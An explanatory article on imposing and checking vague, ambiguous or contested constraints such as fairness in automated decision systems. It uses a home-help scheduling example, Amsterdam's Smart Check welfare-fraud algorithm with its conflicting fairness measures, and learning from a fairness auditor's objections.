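# Soft and imprecise constraints on automated decisions: imposing and checking them without a formula

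## What is a soft or imprecise constraint?

A decision system is a program that makes or recommends choices affecting people: whom a tax office investigates, which patient a clinic sees first, who works on Sunday. Besides speed and low cost, the organisation that runs one usually wants its choices to meet certain conditions, which engineers call constraints. Some constraints are easy to give to a machine, such as "nobody works more than 48 hours a week", because a shift planner can count hours. Others are phrased in everyday language, such as "be fair" or "do what the residents want", and are harder to give to a machine because nobody can say exactly which decisions they rule out, even though everyone understands them.

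A city might use a computer program to assign 100 home-help visits a week to elderly and disabled people. On each visit a helper washes, dresses or feeds someone, and some visit times suit the family better than others. The city council's only instruction to the program might be to "be fair and respect families' wishes about timing". The stakeholders, meaning the people the decisions affect and those who must answer for them, include the people receiving help, their families, the helpers and the council.

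### Tolerance and wording

A hard constraint must hold, so the program rejects any option that breaks it. A soft constraint can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and the program may trade it off against other aims. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager's shift plan with a rule that a worker takes only one shift at a time (hard) and a preference for two consecutive days off (soft). In mathematical optimisation, as in *ASTOR* (2026), hard constraints define the set of feasible options, and each soft constraint has a violation function, which measures how far an option is from satisfying it as a non-negative number.

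*Non-functional Requirements as Qualities, with a Spice of Ontology* (Li, Horkoff and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes tolerance in the share of cases where a requirement must hold from tolerance in the degree to which it must hold in each. Suppose the city wants every visit to start within 30 minutes of the requested time. It can loosen the share by requiring this of only 95 visits out of 100, or loosen the degree by counting a visit that starts 35 minutes off as nearly good enough.

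Precision is a separate matter, and it lies in the wording. A constraint is imprecise if its words do not settle, for every case, whether an option satisfies it. Li and colleagues give two software requirements that bring out the difference. One asks for search results "in an acceptable time", which is imprecise. The other asks that an operation finish within 5 seconds. That is exact, yet it leaves open whether the customer would put up with 5.7. All four combinations occur in the home-help case:

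| | Precise wording | Imprecise wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | No helper has two visits at the same time. | No frail person ever goes without help for dangerously long. |
| **Soft** | Start each visit within 30 minutes of the requested time; every miss counts against the schedule. | Respect families' wishes about timing, as far as other aims allow. |

People tend to forget the top right-hand cell. The council will not trade the safety of frail people for anything else, but it has no figure for "dangerously long". Lawyers would call this constraint a standard rather than a rule, because someone decides what it requires only when judging a case.

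Work on language models often merges the two distinctions. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a method for training models to follow instructions, uses a prompt to sort constraints into "hard" ones, which a script can check, and "soft" ones, which a person has to interpret. *U-Define*, a planning tool, checks hard constraints with a model checker, a program that searches all the ways a plan could unfold for a breach of a logical formula. It checks soft constraints with an LLM judge, a large language model asked whether an output meets a constraint stated in words. This pairing fits only two of the four cells, hard and precise constraints and soft and imprecise ones. The preference for two consecutive days off is soft, but anyone can check it by counting, so it hardly needs an LLM judge. The constraint on frail people is hard, but someone or something has to put a number on "dangerously long" before a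 model checker can check it.

*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles this better by treating how strictly a constraint binds and how explicitly it is stated as separate characteristics, which can occur in any combination. An explicit constraint can still be imprecise. The council's instruction is written down for all to read, but it leaves most of the hard cases open.

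### Vague, ambiguous and contested words

Suppose a family asks for a visit "around nine". The phrase has one meaning, but that meaning has no sharp boundary, which philosophers call vagueness. A visit at 9:05 respects the wish, and a visit at noon does not. A visit at 9:40 is a borderline case, because the program has neither clearly met the constraint nor clearly broken it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes borderline cases as doubtful ones that give rise to competing verdicts. For example, two conscientious supervisors could give opposite answers about the same 9:40 visit.

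More information resolves some doubts of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry distinguishes relative borderline cases, where one particular way of finding out has failed, from absolute ones, where no inquiry would help. If an application form does not show whether a man can get out of bed alone, a nurse can go and look. But the city may know to the second when the 9:40 visit began and still be unable to tell whether it was "around nine". If the family says that 9:40 is fine, they are making a new decision rather than reporting what "around nine" meant all along. In 1902, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed this kind of uncertainty to the speaker's own habits of language, which had never settled such a case.

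Adding a third category, "unclear", to the program's "respected" and "not respected" does not remove the vagueness, because someone must still decide the minute at which "unclear" begins, and 9:15 is no better founded than 9:20. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, because "borderline case" seems to have borderline cases of its own, though a few philosophers think the phenomenon is an illusion. The city can instead adopt a sharpening, which is one admissible way of making the phrase exact. "Between 8:40 and 9:20" and "between 8:30 and 9:30" are both sharpenings of "around nine". "Any time before noon" is not, because it counts clear failures as successes. Ordinary usage does not determine which admissible sharpening to adopt, so people have to choose one on grounds such as simplicity.

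"Fair" is a different kind of problem because it is ambiguous, meaning that it has several distinct meanings. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) sets out three, familiar from theories of distributive justice: equality, priority for those in greater need, and enough for everyone. Suppose 50 households share the 100 visits, and 10 of them include someone who cannot get out of bed alone. Equality gives every household two visits. Priority for need might give six to each of the 10 and one to each of the other 40. If four visits are enough for a household with a bedridden person and one is enough for any other, giving everyone enough takes 80 visits and leaves 20 to allocate on other grounds. The equal schedule would leave each of the 10 households two visits short of enough. Most fairness formulas in computing express equality, so a city that uses a standard formula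 has already chosen a meaning, perhaps without noticing.

The council can clear up an ambiguity in a way in which it cannot clear up a borderline case: it can declare which meaning it had in mind, and the word allows that. But vagueness then tends to reappear one level down. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, make the point with "harmful", which may mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. Fix on emotional harm, and it is still often unclear whether a given remark causes any. In the same way, a council that opts for fairness by need will find people whose need is neither clearly greater nor clearly less than their neighbours'. (Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity" as an umbrella term for both phenomena. The two call for different remedies, which is a reason to keep the words apart.)

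A declaration by the council may not end the quarrel either. If the council says it meant something other than equal shares by "fair", a family that believes in equal shares will say that the council is wrong about fairness. The philosopher Gallie described such words in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). Using one credits someone with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it. Each side also knows that others dispute its use of the word, and uses the word against them. In Gallie's invented example, a bowling championship has no points and no judges. One team works on speed, another on direction and another on swerve, and each team's supporters maintain that theirs plays the game best.

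Gallie argued that the teams are playing one game, rather than different games with the same name, if they all derived their styles from a common exemplar whose play they all accept as the way to play. It is debatable whether "fair" passes this test in the home-help case. Both camps would agree on some clear cases, such as that selling a visit for a bribe is unfair. Such agreement is weaker than a shared exemplar, but it means they share more than the word itself.

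Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, are certain that fairness is contested in this sense. They say that researchers who argue over rival fairness formulas are mostly arguing about values, and should do so openly, because mathematics makes the argument inaccessible to the people the system affects.

### Soft goals and satisficing

Administrators and engineers met this difficulty long before language models. In 1934–35, Herbert Simon studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The heads of the two responsible agencies seemed to agree on the aims of the recreation programme, but they fought continually over its money. Simon (1978) recalled in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* that one saw a playground as a green oasis in a crowded city, and the other saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance. Neither could calculate how much an extra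 dollar of maintenance or supervision would add to their common aim, so each turned to a more immediate aim of his own.

Simon asked more generally what people do when they cannot work out the best option. He answered that they form an aspiration level, an idea of how good an option they ought to find, and search until something reaches it. The level rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. He called this satisficing. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces the concept to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*.

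Software engineers later borrowed the word. Clients ask for programs that are flexible, secure and easy to use, but there is no clear-cut test for any of these. In a framework from 1992, analysts began to call such requests soft goals. They count a soft goal as "satisficed" when there is enough evidence for it and little against it, and they leave the decision to the stakeholders when the evidence is weak or mixed. They break each soft goal into smaller ones, then mark which design choices help or hurt which goals. For the home-help program, respect for families' wishes might break down into keeping to the requested hour, warning the family of changes and sending a familiar helper. Letting families reserve the popular morning hours helps the program keep to the requested hour, but it hurts fairness if the quickest families to ask take all the mornings.

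Simon's idea of satisficing changed somewhat when software analysts borrowed it. A house seller who accepts the first offer above a fixed price is satisficing in Simon's sense. The seller has an exact threshold but gives up the search for the best offer. A software analyst has no threshold for "flexible" and instead looks for good enough evidence that the system is flexible. So the "soft" in "soft goal" mainly means imprecise, although most soft goals are also open to trade-offs.

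Li and colleagues add that most requirements, not only qualities like flexibility, are soft in this sense when a client first states them. Even "upon request, the system shall schedule a meeting" leaves open whether weekends count and what should happen in a power cut.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) applies soft goals to AI agents, where checking the inputs to a tool helps security and running the tool hurts it. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (2026) gives conflicting soft goals numerical weights to show their priority, which is a step from words towards a formula.

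### With and without a formula

Formalisation means replacing a constraint in words with an exact formula or test that a machine can compute. Li and colleagues do this in a single line, replacing an "acceptable" search time with one of at most 8 seconds. The city could likewise replace "around nine" with "between 8:30 and 9:30", which selects one sharpening of a vague phrase. It could also replace "fair" with "the number of visits to any two households differs by at most one", which selects one meaning of an ambiguous word. Jacobs and Wallach speak of operationalising a concept, and they warn against confusing the concept with its measure, because getting from one to the other always requires assumptions.

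Software can turn a plain-language instruction into an exact formula without a person writing it. *ContextCov* (2026) does this by converting the instructions programmers leave for AI coding agents into executable checks. Given "Use pnpm" (pnpm is a program that installs software packages), it blocks three other installers everywhere in the project, even though a human reader might take the instruction more narrowly. It is deliberately strict because a developer can override a false alarm but won't see a missed violation.

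Formalisation can also keep some of the imprecision. In *XAI-LAW* (2026), a tool for modelling legal decisions, the line between robbery and snatch theft depends on how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body, which has no objective measure. The program therefore returns a separate answer for each of a range of possible levels. A photograph showing a gap between the handbag and the victim's waist then rules out some of them.

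A formula can also be learned from data, and it counts as a formula whether or not anyone can read it. Suppose the city trained a program on its supervisors' past decisions to give any schedule a fairness score. Nobody would have defined fairness, but the program would still compute a number and act on it.

A system works without a formula only if no exact test replaces the wording of the constraint at any stage. A supervisor who reads the week's schedule and sends it back as unfair is a clear example. A language model that reads the council's sentence alongside the schedule is harder to classify. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a real case of this kind, in which an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for depictions of "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. A language model is a mathematical function, so in one sense a formula produces every verdict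 it gives. But what the city does when the verdict and the wording seem to disagree matters more. The council's sentence is still the constraint if officials treat the verdict as a fallible reading of it and go back to the sentence, but a numerical test has replaced it if a schedule passes because its score exceeds 0.8.

The council's instruction therefore raises two problems, imposing it and checking it. Imposing it means getting the program to assign its 100 visits fairly and with regard to families' wishes, although those words do not settle which schedules qualify. Checking it means finding out at the end of the week whether the program did so. A formula deals with both problems, because the same test guides the program and checks the result, though it may no longer test what the council asked for. Without a formula, each problem needs its own answer, and checking may well be harder.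 When a supervisor calls the 9:40 visit a breach and a colleague disagrees, the log can't show whether one of them has made a mistake, the case is borderline, or they differ over what respecting a wish requires, because the entry is the same in each case.

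## What is lost when fairness or a wish becomes a formula?

Doing without a formula means giving up a good deal. A computer can search millions of schedules for the best one only if it has a way to score them. With a formula, an inspector can rerun the calculation a year later and get the same answer. People can also object to a formula more specifically. If the council publishes the rule that no two households' visits may differ by more than one, the daughter of a bedridden man can quote it and explain what is wrong with it. She would find it much harder to challenge a rule that only says "be fair", since officials can always reply that they were trying to be fair.

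To get these benefits, the council has to choose a formula, and the wording of its wishes rarely determines which one. This is true even of wishes that are soft but precise.

### Weights, priorities and degrees

One common method multiplies each violation by a weight, adds the results to whatever else the program is minimizing, and looks for the option with the lowest total. *ASTOR* gives the example of a nurse, Alice, whose manager is planning her eight-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. She has Wednesday off and must work at least 16 hours. She strongly prefers to work Monday and Tuesday and slightly prefers to work Thursday, while the manager wants to keep her hours down. Suppose each hour worked adds one point, a missed strong preference adds three, and a missed slight preference adds one. Working only Monday and Tuesday then scores 16 + 1 = 17 points, and adding Thursday raises the total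 to 24, so the program does not schedule Alice for Thursday.

If we multiply both penalties by nine, a strong preference still counts three times as much as a slight one, but the two-day week now totals 16 + 9 = 25 points and the three-day week still totals 24, so Alice works Thursday after all. We can learn from her words at most how her wishes compare with one another, but the schedule changed because we changed how many hours of hospital pay a slight preference is worth.

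A strict (lexicographic) priority order needs no such exchange rate. The program satisfies the strongest preferences as far as it can, uses the weaker ones to choose among the remaining schedules, and uses cost only to break ties. Under this order, Alice gets all three days. The drawback is that the program never gives up any of a higher aim, even for a large gain on a lower one. If the city ranked families' wishes about timing above travel costs, the program would send a helper across town and back to bring one visit five minutes closer to the requested time.

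*Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment* (Bellman and Zadeh, 1970) also deals with imprecise wording. Its example of a constraint is that a cost should not be "substantially higher" than some fixed sum. In this approach, each option satisfies such a constraint to a degree between 0 and 1. An option's score is its lowest degree, and the best option is the one with the highest score. Suppose a family wants a visit "around nine", and the helper should not cut the previous visit much short. The degrees below are invented, as they would have to be in practice.

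| Start | "Around nine" | Previous visit not cut much short | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9:20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.40 |
| 9:40 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 | **0.45** |
| 10:00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The program selects 9:20 if it takes the minimum of the degrees, and 9:40 if it multiplies them, which is another standard way of expressing "and". Orlovski (1983), in *Problems of Decision-Making with Fuzzy Information*, advises choosing the operation that fits the meaning in the situation, which is sensible but leaves the choice to someone's judgement. The degrees matter just as much. A supervisor who rated 9:40 at 0.55 rather than 0.45 would change the winner under the minimum too, and nobody's sense of "around nine" is precise enough to distinguish those ratings. The fuzzy method removes the sharp boundary between respecting a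 wish and ignoring it, but it requires an exact number for every minute of the morning.

Degrees still have a use, because sharp boundaries can be unfair. Dujmovic, Kreinovich and Kosheleva, in *How to Avoid Unfair Discreteness in Decision Making*, describe a rule that lets a patient with a temperature of 100.0°F stay at home and sends one with 99.9°F to work. They propose a lottery in which the chance of the benefit rises smoothly with need, and look for a formula to set the odds. Maximising society's total benefit restores the threshold, since the neediest get the benefit for certain and everyone else gets nothing. Next they maximise the product of people's expected benefits, rather than the minimum, because one person's scale of happiness may not be comparable with another's. This gives the healthy and the very sick the same chance. They get a smooth curve only when they add each person's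 concern for society as a whole. They rejected the first two formulas because the results did not sound fair, but none of the three formulas includes that judgement of fairness.

### From prose to model

Language models can now do much of the translating. In *ASTOR*, a model writes out the problem in a small formal language, with separate places for hard constraints, soft constraints and priorities, and ordinary software turns the result into code for an optimisation program. In tests published in October 2026, *ASTOR* reached the correct optimum on 88.5% of 355 problems in areas such as travel and nurse rostering. The next-best method, a panel of cooperating AI agents, reached it on 84.8%, and a model that answered the question directly did so on 52.7%. On the 15 nurse-rostering problems, *ASTOR* found 8 optima, while two simpler methods each found 9.

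Scoring answers to soft preferences requires someone to decide how much each preference counts. The nurse problems came from published data with numerical penalties of 1, 2, 3 and 100. The benchmark replaced these with "slightly prefers", "prefers", "strongly prefers" and "far more serious", hid the numbers from the models, and then used them to score the rosters. So "strongly" counts three times as much as "slightly" only because the original data had a penalty of 3. The travel problems rank preferences by verb, with what must hold first, then what the traveller plans, then what the traveller wants. These conventions are reasonable, but real travellers may not follow them.

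On the 75 problems written for the benchmark, *ASTOR* found the wrong solution six times. In five of these, it combined preferences and cost into one weighted sum where the request required a strict order of priority, and so gave up wishes to save money. In the sixth, it gave top priority to the wishes that, according to the request, should be given up first.

Most of the wishes in these problems are also precise, such as "at least 10 crew-days go to native planting". They are soft but precise constraints, like starting each visit within 30 minutes of the requested time. The 88.5% is good evidence that a model can recover how strongly people hold wishes whose content is already exact, but weaker evidence about "respect families' wishes", where the difficulty is working out what the wish requires.

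### Amsterdam's fair algorithm

Amsterdam made a serious attempt to turn fairness into a formula. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a program to pick out the applications for welfare benefits that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half the time they find nothing wrong. The program was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, which did not include gender, nationality or age, and flagged it if the score exceeded 0.56.

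Leaving nationality out does not guarantee equal treatment of nationalities, because other characteristics can correlate with it. The city therefore measured the results by group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which rests on tests that the city ran for the journalists on its own records, gives four measures for the first version of the program:

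| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the program flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people it flags, what share did not warrant investigation? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Of the whole group, what share does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Of the people who did not warrant investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

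For the same set of decisions, three of the measures show that the program was harder on non-Dutch applicants, while the false discovery rate shows that it was harder on Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Its officials had considered what a groundless investigation does to people, and wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. They thought the false discovery rate was more a measure of the program's efficiency than of its effect on vulnerable groups. The advisory council that represented benefit recipients wanted no such program at all. Still, the city chose among the meanings of "fair" deliberately, for reasons that others could examine, and it is hard to see how a city could make that choice much more responsibly.

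The false positive share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, and Lighthouse Reports sometimes writes "rate" where the city's measure was the share. The share divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, while the rate divides it by only those who should not be flagged. Suppose a program wrongly flags 10 people in each of two groups of 100. The false positive share is 10% in both. But if 50 people in one group and 80 in the other should not be flagged, the false positive rates are 20% and 12.5%.

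The city first tried the program on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, which investigators re-examined without consequences for the applicants. The program was 30% more likely to flag people wrongly if they lacked Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely if their nationality was non-Western. By contrast, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the human caseworkers the program was meant to replace more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women.

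The city's data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one among the cases that had warranted investigation, and did the reverse among the cases that had not. This weakened the link the program could learn between the circumstances of non-Western applicants and mistakes, and the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. But the gap in their false discovery rates grew, as did the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

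In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected program, and the bias reversed. The program was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports found that it also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. But Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the program appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

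Even the pilot's dates differ between sources. It ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, from April to August according to Openresearch.amsterdam, and from April to July according to the government's Algorithm Register. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final shelving to autumn 2024.

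The journalists could not establish why the bias reversed. One possible cause is the training data, in which more than half the cases warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. An adjustment that equalises a measure on one set of people may not equalise it on another. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a similar problem in hiring. Sariola and colleagues resampled data until the usual measures showed parity, but a gap of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from an audit study.

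Most of the exact percentages also depended on an imprecise judgement. Statistical parity only counts flags, but the other three measures, including the one the city chose, depend on whether an application really was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that its labelling of past cases was open to subjective interpretation. Using a formula moved the imprecision from the word "fair" to the data, where fewer people would look for it.

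Still, Smart Check offers some support for using formulas. Formulas revealed both the reversed bias and the caseworkers' bias, which nobody had measured before. When the city dropped the program, it went back to those caseworkers.

### Why the measures conflict

Part of Amsterdam's trouble was arithmetic. If half of a group of 100 applicants warrant investigation and the program misses 40% of those 50, it catches 30. If 60% of its flags are correct, it also wrongly flags 20 applicants. That is 20 of the 50 who don't warrant investigation, so the false positive rate is 40%.

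Now take another 100 applicants, only 20 of whom warrant investigation, and suppose the program is equally reliable. It misses 40% of the 20 and catches 12. Since 60% of its flags are right, it also wrongly flags 8 of the 80 honest applicants, a false positive rate of 0.1. An honest applicant in the first group is four times as likely to be investigated as one in the second, although flags are equally likely to be right in both groups and the program misses the same proportion of real cases.

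Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, puts this in one equation:

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

In the equation, p is the base rate, the proportion of a group that warrants investigation. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of flags that are right, or one minus the false discovery rate. FNR is the false negative rate, the proportion of real cases that the program misses, and FPR is the false positive rate. The equation follows from counting, as in the example. The program correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by 1 − p, the proportion of the group that does not warrant investigation, gives the FPR.

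Suppose two groups have different base rates and the program has the same PPV in both, with all these values strictly between 0 and 1. Then the groups can share either a false positive rate or a false negative rate, but not both. In the example, the program could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.1 and keep 60% of its flags there correct, but only by missing 85% of the real cases in that group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem for risk scores, which also has exceptions for equal base rates and perfect prediction.

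Amsterdam's chosen measure, the false positive share, conflicts with the false positive rate when groups have different base rates. A group's false positive share equals its false positive rate multiplied by 1 − p, where p is its base rate. If two such groups have the same share, their rates must therefore differ, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly. The figures for the first version of Smart Check imply base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. With those base rates, equal false positive shares would mean that a non-Dutch applicant who should not be flagged is nearly a third more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant who should not be. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is fair, but the city had already settled the question by choosing its formula.

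The theorem rules out equality on every measure at once, but not progress on every measure at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the result when it calls it "mathematically guaranteed" that reducing bias in the false positive rate will increase bias on another measure when base rates differ. Suppose an earlier and worse program had flagged 90 people in the first group, 45 of them rightly, and 10 in the second, 8 rightly. Replacing it with the program in the example cuts the gap in false positive rates from 87.5 percentage points to 30, the gap in false discovery rates from 30 points to zero, and the gap in the share of people flagged from 80 points to 30. The gap in Amsterdam's false discovery rate did grow after the reweighting, but the theorem did not require it to.

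In practice the conflict is often milder than the theorem suggests. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers who tolerated small differences found many models that were approximately fair on several conflicting measures. According to *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), there tends to be more room for such compromises as predictions improve. Designers can also meet different criteria at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites a method that makes a risk score mean the same for every group, then equalises error rates across groups in the yes-or-no decisions based on it. A city that accepts approximate fairness still has to specify how much difference it will tolerate.

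Equality on these measures may not be worth having. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) show how a group's false positive rate can fall without anyone faring better. When courts decide whom to detain before trial, this rate is the share of people detained among those who would not reoffend. It falls if more people who would not reoffend enter the group while the number wrongly detained stays the same. Less accurate predictions can sometimes also lower the rate, but then people are detained by chance rather than because they are risky.

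*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria, however long, can certify a program as fair, because groups can still differ in some respect that the checklist leaves out. Hans de Zwart, who advised Amsterdam informally, had made much the same objection in a letter to the city. He argued that correcting the program for migrants as a whole would not protect migrant women, and that correcting it for migrant women would not protect those in particular postcodes. The theorem still allows approximate fairness, and it bounds how much unfairness can remain after a program meets a given number of well-chosen criteria.

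### Equality law without a threshold

American employment law has something close to a formula, the four-fifths rule. If an employer selects members of a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group, that counts as evidence of discrimination. European Union law has no general equivalent. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that legislators left it out deliberately, writing the rules in general terms so that they could work in every member state. Courts decide in each case which group has suffered a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how serious the harm is, which statistics are relevant, and whether the difference is justified. The size of the gap the law accepts depends on the kind of harm, whether it affects a minority, and whether it continues an older injustice in that country.

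Wachter and colleagues call this "contextual equality" and regard the flexibility as a strength. A developer who writes one measure and one threshold into a program in effect takes over decisions that the law gives to judges. The researchers therefore conclude that automating fairness may be impossible in Europe.

Much of the reply to them is in their own paper, where they admit that judging case by case has produced contradictory tests and uneven protection across Europe. This approach may also help an organisation that wants to discriminate, because the organisation can pick whichever measure makes its program look best. It also relies on people noticing that something is wrong. A woman turned away by an employer who makes a remark about mothers has some reason to complain, but a job applicant who gets a low score may never learn that others like her got one too.

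Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a statistic, conditional demographic disparity. It measures whether a group makes up a larger share of the people refused than of the people accepted, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. In Amsterdam, this could mean comparing Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the same housing situation. The statistic is meant as evidence for a court, which would still have to decide whether housing is a proper basis for comparison and whether any remaining gap is justified. The paper's title is thus stronger than its conclusion, since Wachter and colleagues think courts badly need a formula to provide evidence, though they object to letting one decide the case.

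A more basic reply is that a program applies an exact rule whether or not anyone has defined fairness. Smart Check would have had some false positive rate for each group even if the city had never calculated one. If a city declines to choose a measure, the program still goes on deciding, and most applicants never go to court, so this does not leave the decisions to a judge. The reply seems right, and it is a strong reason to measure, but a weaker reason to treat equality on one measure as the goal, since a city can calculate all four of Amsterdam's figures without settling which gaps matter.

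Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* describes a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights by Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology. Weerts found that fairness measures can show that a hiring program selects more men than women, and by how much, but not whether there is a good reason for the difference, which population to compare against, or what harm it does to the women. She is also wary of building equal selection into the program as a constraint, because many of the countless ways to satisfy it have nothing to do with the reason for wanting it. For instance, the program could meet the constraint by choosing the women at random.

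A court reviewing Smart Check would have had to decide whether to compare Dutch applicants with non-Dutch ones or migrant mothers with everyone else, and whether an unnecessary home visit is a serious harm. Judges can leave such questions open until they have to decide them in a case, and then use the answer as a guide in the next one.

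## Can a constraint be imposed by judging cases instead of defining it?

A program can also learn from rulings on single cases, if somebody makes enough of them. Suppose the city also uses a program to decide who gets home help, and an experienced supervisor reviews its decisions every week. She could not write down a measure of fairness, but she can point to two applicants and object that the program has treated them too differently. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) presents a mathematical model of such a person, who "knows unfairness when he sees it", and examines how well a program can do with only the objections to guide it. Later researchers call such a person an auditor, which here means anyone who reports breaches of a constraint, with or without a definition of it.

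### Similar people, similar treatment

Amsterdam's measures compared groups. Individual fairness, an idea that Gillen and colleagues take from a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and others, compares persons, and requires a program to treat similar people similarly. Making this exact takes a distance between any two applicants, which is small when the differences between them hardly matter for the decision. The program gives each applicant a chance of approval, and it is fair to applicants i and j if

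|π(i) − π(j)| ≤ d(i, j)

where π(i) is the chance that i gets and d(i, j) is the distance between the two. At distance 0 they must get the same chance. At distance 1 the program may approve one for certain and turn the other down.

For example, the program might give a chance of 0.8 to a widow with a bad hip and 0.5 to a widower with a bad knee. The supervisor thinks the two are nearly alike. She doesn't have to put a number on the distance between them, but if she did, it would be 0.1. She also tolerates small discrepancies, up to 0.05. The excess is then 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.15, so she objects. She would not have objected if the chances had been 0.6 and 0.5. The program receives only the names of the two applicants, never the 0.1 or the 0.15.

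A program that rejects every applicant treats them all alike, so an auditor of this kind cannot fault it. The researchers therefore always pair individual fairness with a second aim, such as making few wrong decisions about who needs help. The two aims can conflict. Gillen and colleagues keep the measure of similarity separate from what the program predicts, because they want to allow for a college that favours disadvantaged applicants even if it expects lower grades from them.

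Fairness researchers have had the definition since 2012, but *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) still describes task-specific distance measures as rarely available in practice. With the auditor, nobody has to write the measure down. In the 2018 model, she reports every unfair pair in each batch of applicants. The model assumes that she judges by a hidden Mahalanobis distance, which is the straight-line distance between applicants after their characteristics have been weighted and combined. Each set of weights is one way to make "similar" precise, and every pair she reports rules some of them out. Because only the weights are unknown, the program can commit only a limited number of breaches above any given size, however long it runs. The limit grows with the size of the batches and the number of characteristics.

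### From an objection to a training signal

Real supervisors may not have a distance of that shape, and they won't list every unfair pair. Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2022), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, do without both assumptions. Their method works in rounds:

1. A batch of applicants arrives, say nine in a week, and the program gives each a chance of approval.
2. The auditor looks at the nine applicants and their chances. She names one pair whose chances differ by too much, or reports nothing. If there are several such pairs, she may pick any of them.
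3. The program receives the correct answers, that is, which of the nine really needed help.
4. If the auditor named a pair, the method adds invented records to the training data: many copies of the favoured applicant marked "refuse", and equally many of the other marked "approve". An ordinary learning algorithm, with no fairness component, then trains on the real and invented records together.

There must be enough copies that the program never does better by ignoring the auditor. In a batch of nine, a program can avoid at most nine mistakes by being unfair. The researchers compare it with policies that satisfy a slightly stricter auditor, whose slack might be 0.01 rather than 0.05. Any breach that the real auditor reports is then at least 0.04 too large for the stricter one, so with 250 copies it counts as at least 250 × 0.04 = 10 mistakes, more than the nine the program could have avoided.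 In general, C ≥ (k + 1)/ε, where C is the number of copies, k the size of the batch and ε the difference between the two slacks.

For the widow and the widower, the program's expected number of mistakes on the 500 invented records is 250 × (0.8 + 0.5) = 325. Giving both a chance of 0.65 would lower that to 250, but swapping their chances would lower it further, to 175. The program can therefore reduce its mistakes on the invented records by overcorrecting, and only the real records and the supervisor's next objection limit this.

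Bechavod and colleagues prove a bound on two quantities over T batches. One is the number of extra mistakes the program makes compared with the best single policy to which the stricter auditor would never have objected. The other is the number of batches in which the real auditor objects. For one version of the learning algorithm, which mixes N candidate rules, neither exceeds

(C + k) × √(T × ln N)

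Quadrupling the number of batches only doubles this figure, so the share of weeks with an objection shrinks towards zero. But with 250 copies, batches of nine and 1,000 candidate rules, the bound stays above T for the first 463,000 batches, which is nearly 9,000 years at one batch a week. Until then, it gives no useful guarantee. The bound covers the worst case, in which an adversary picks the applicants. A real program might learn far faster, but the theorem does not guarantee that a city's program would.

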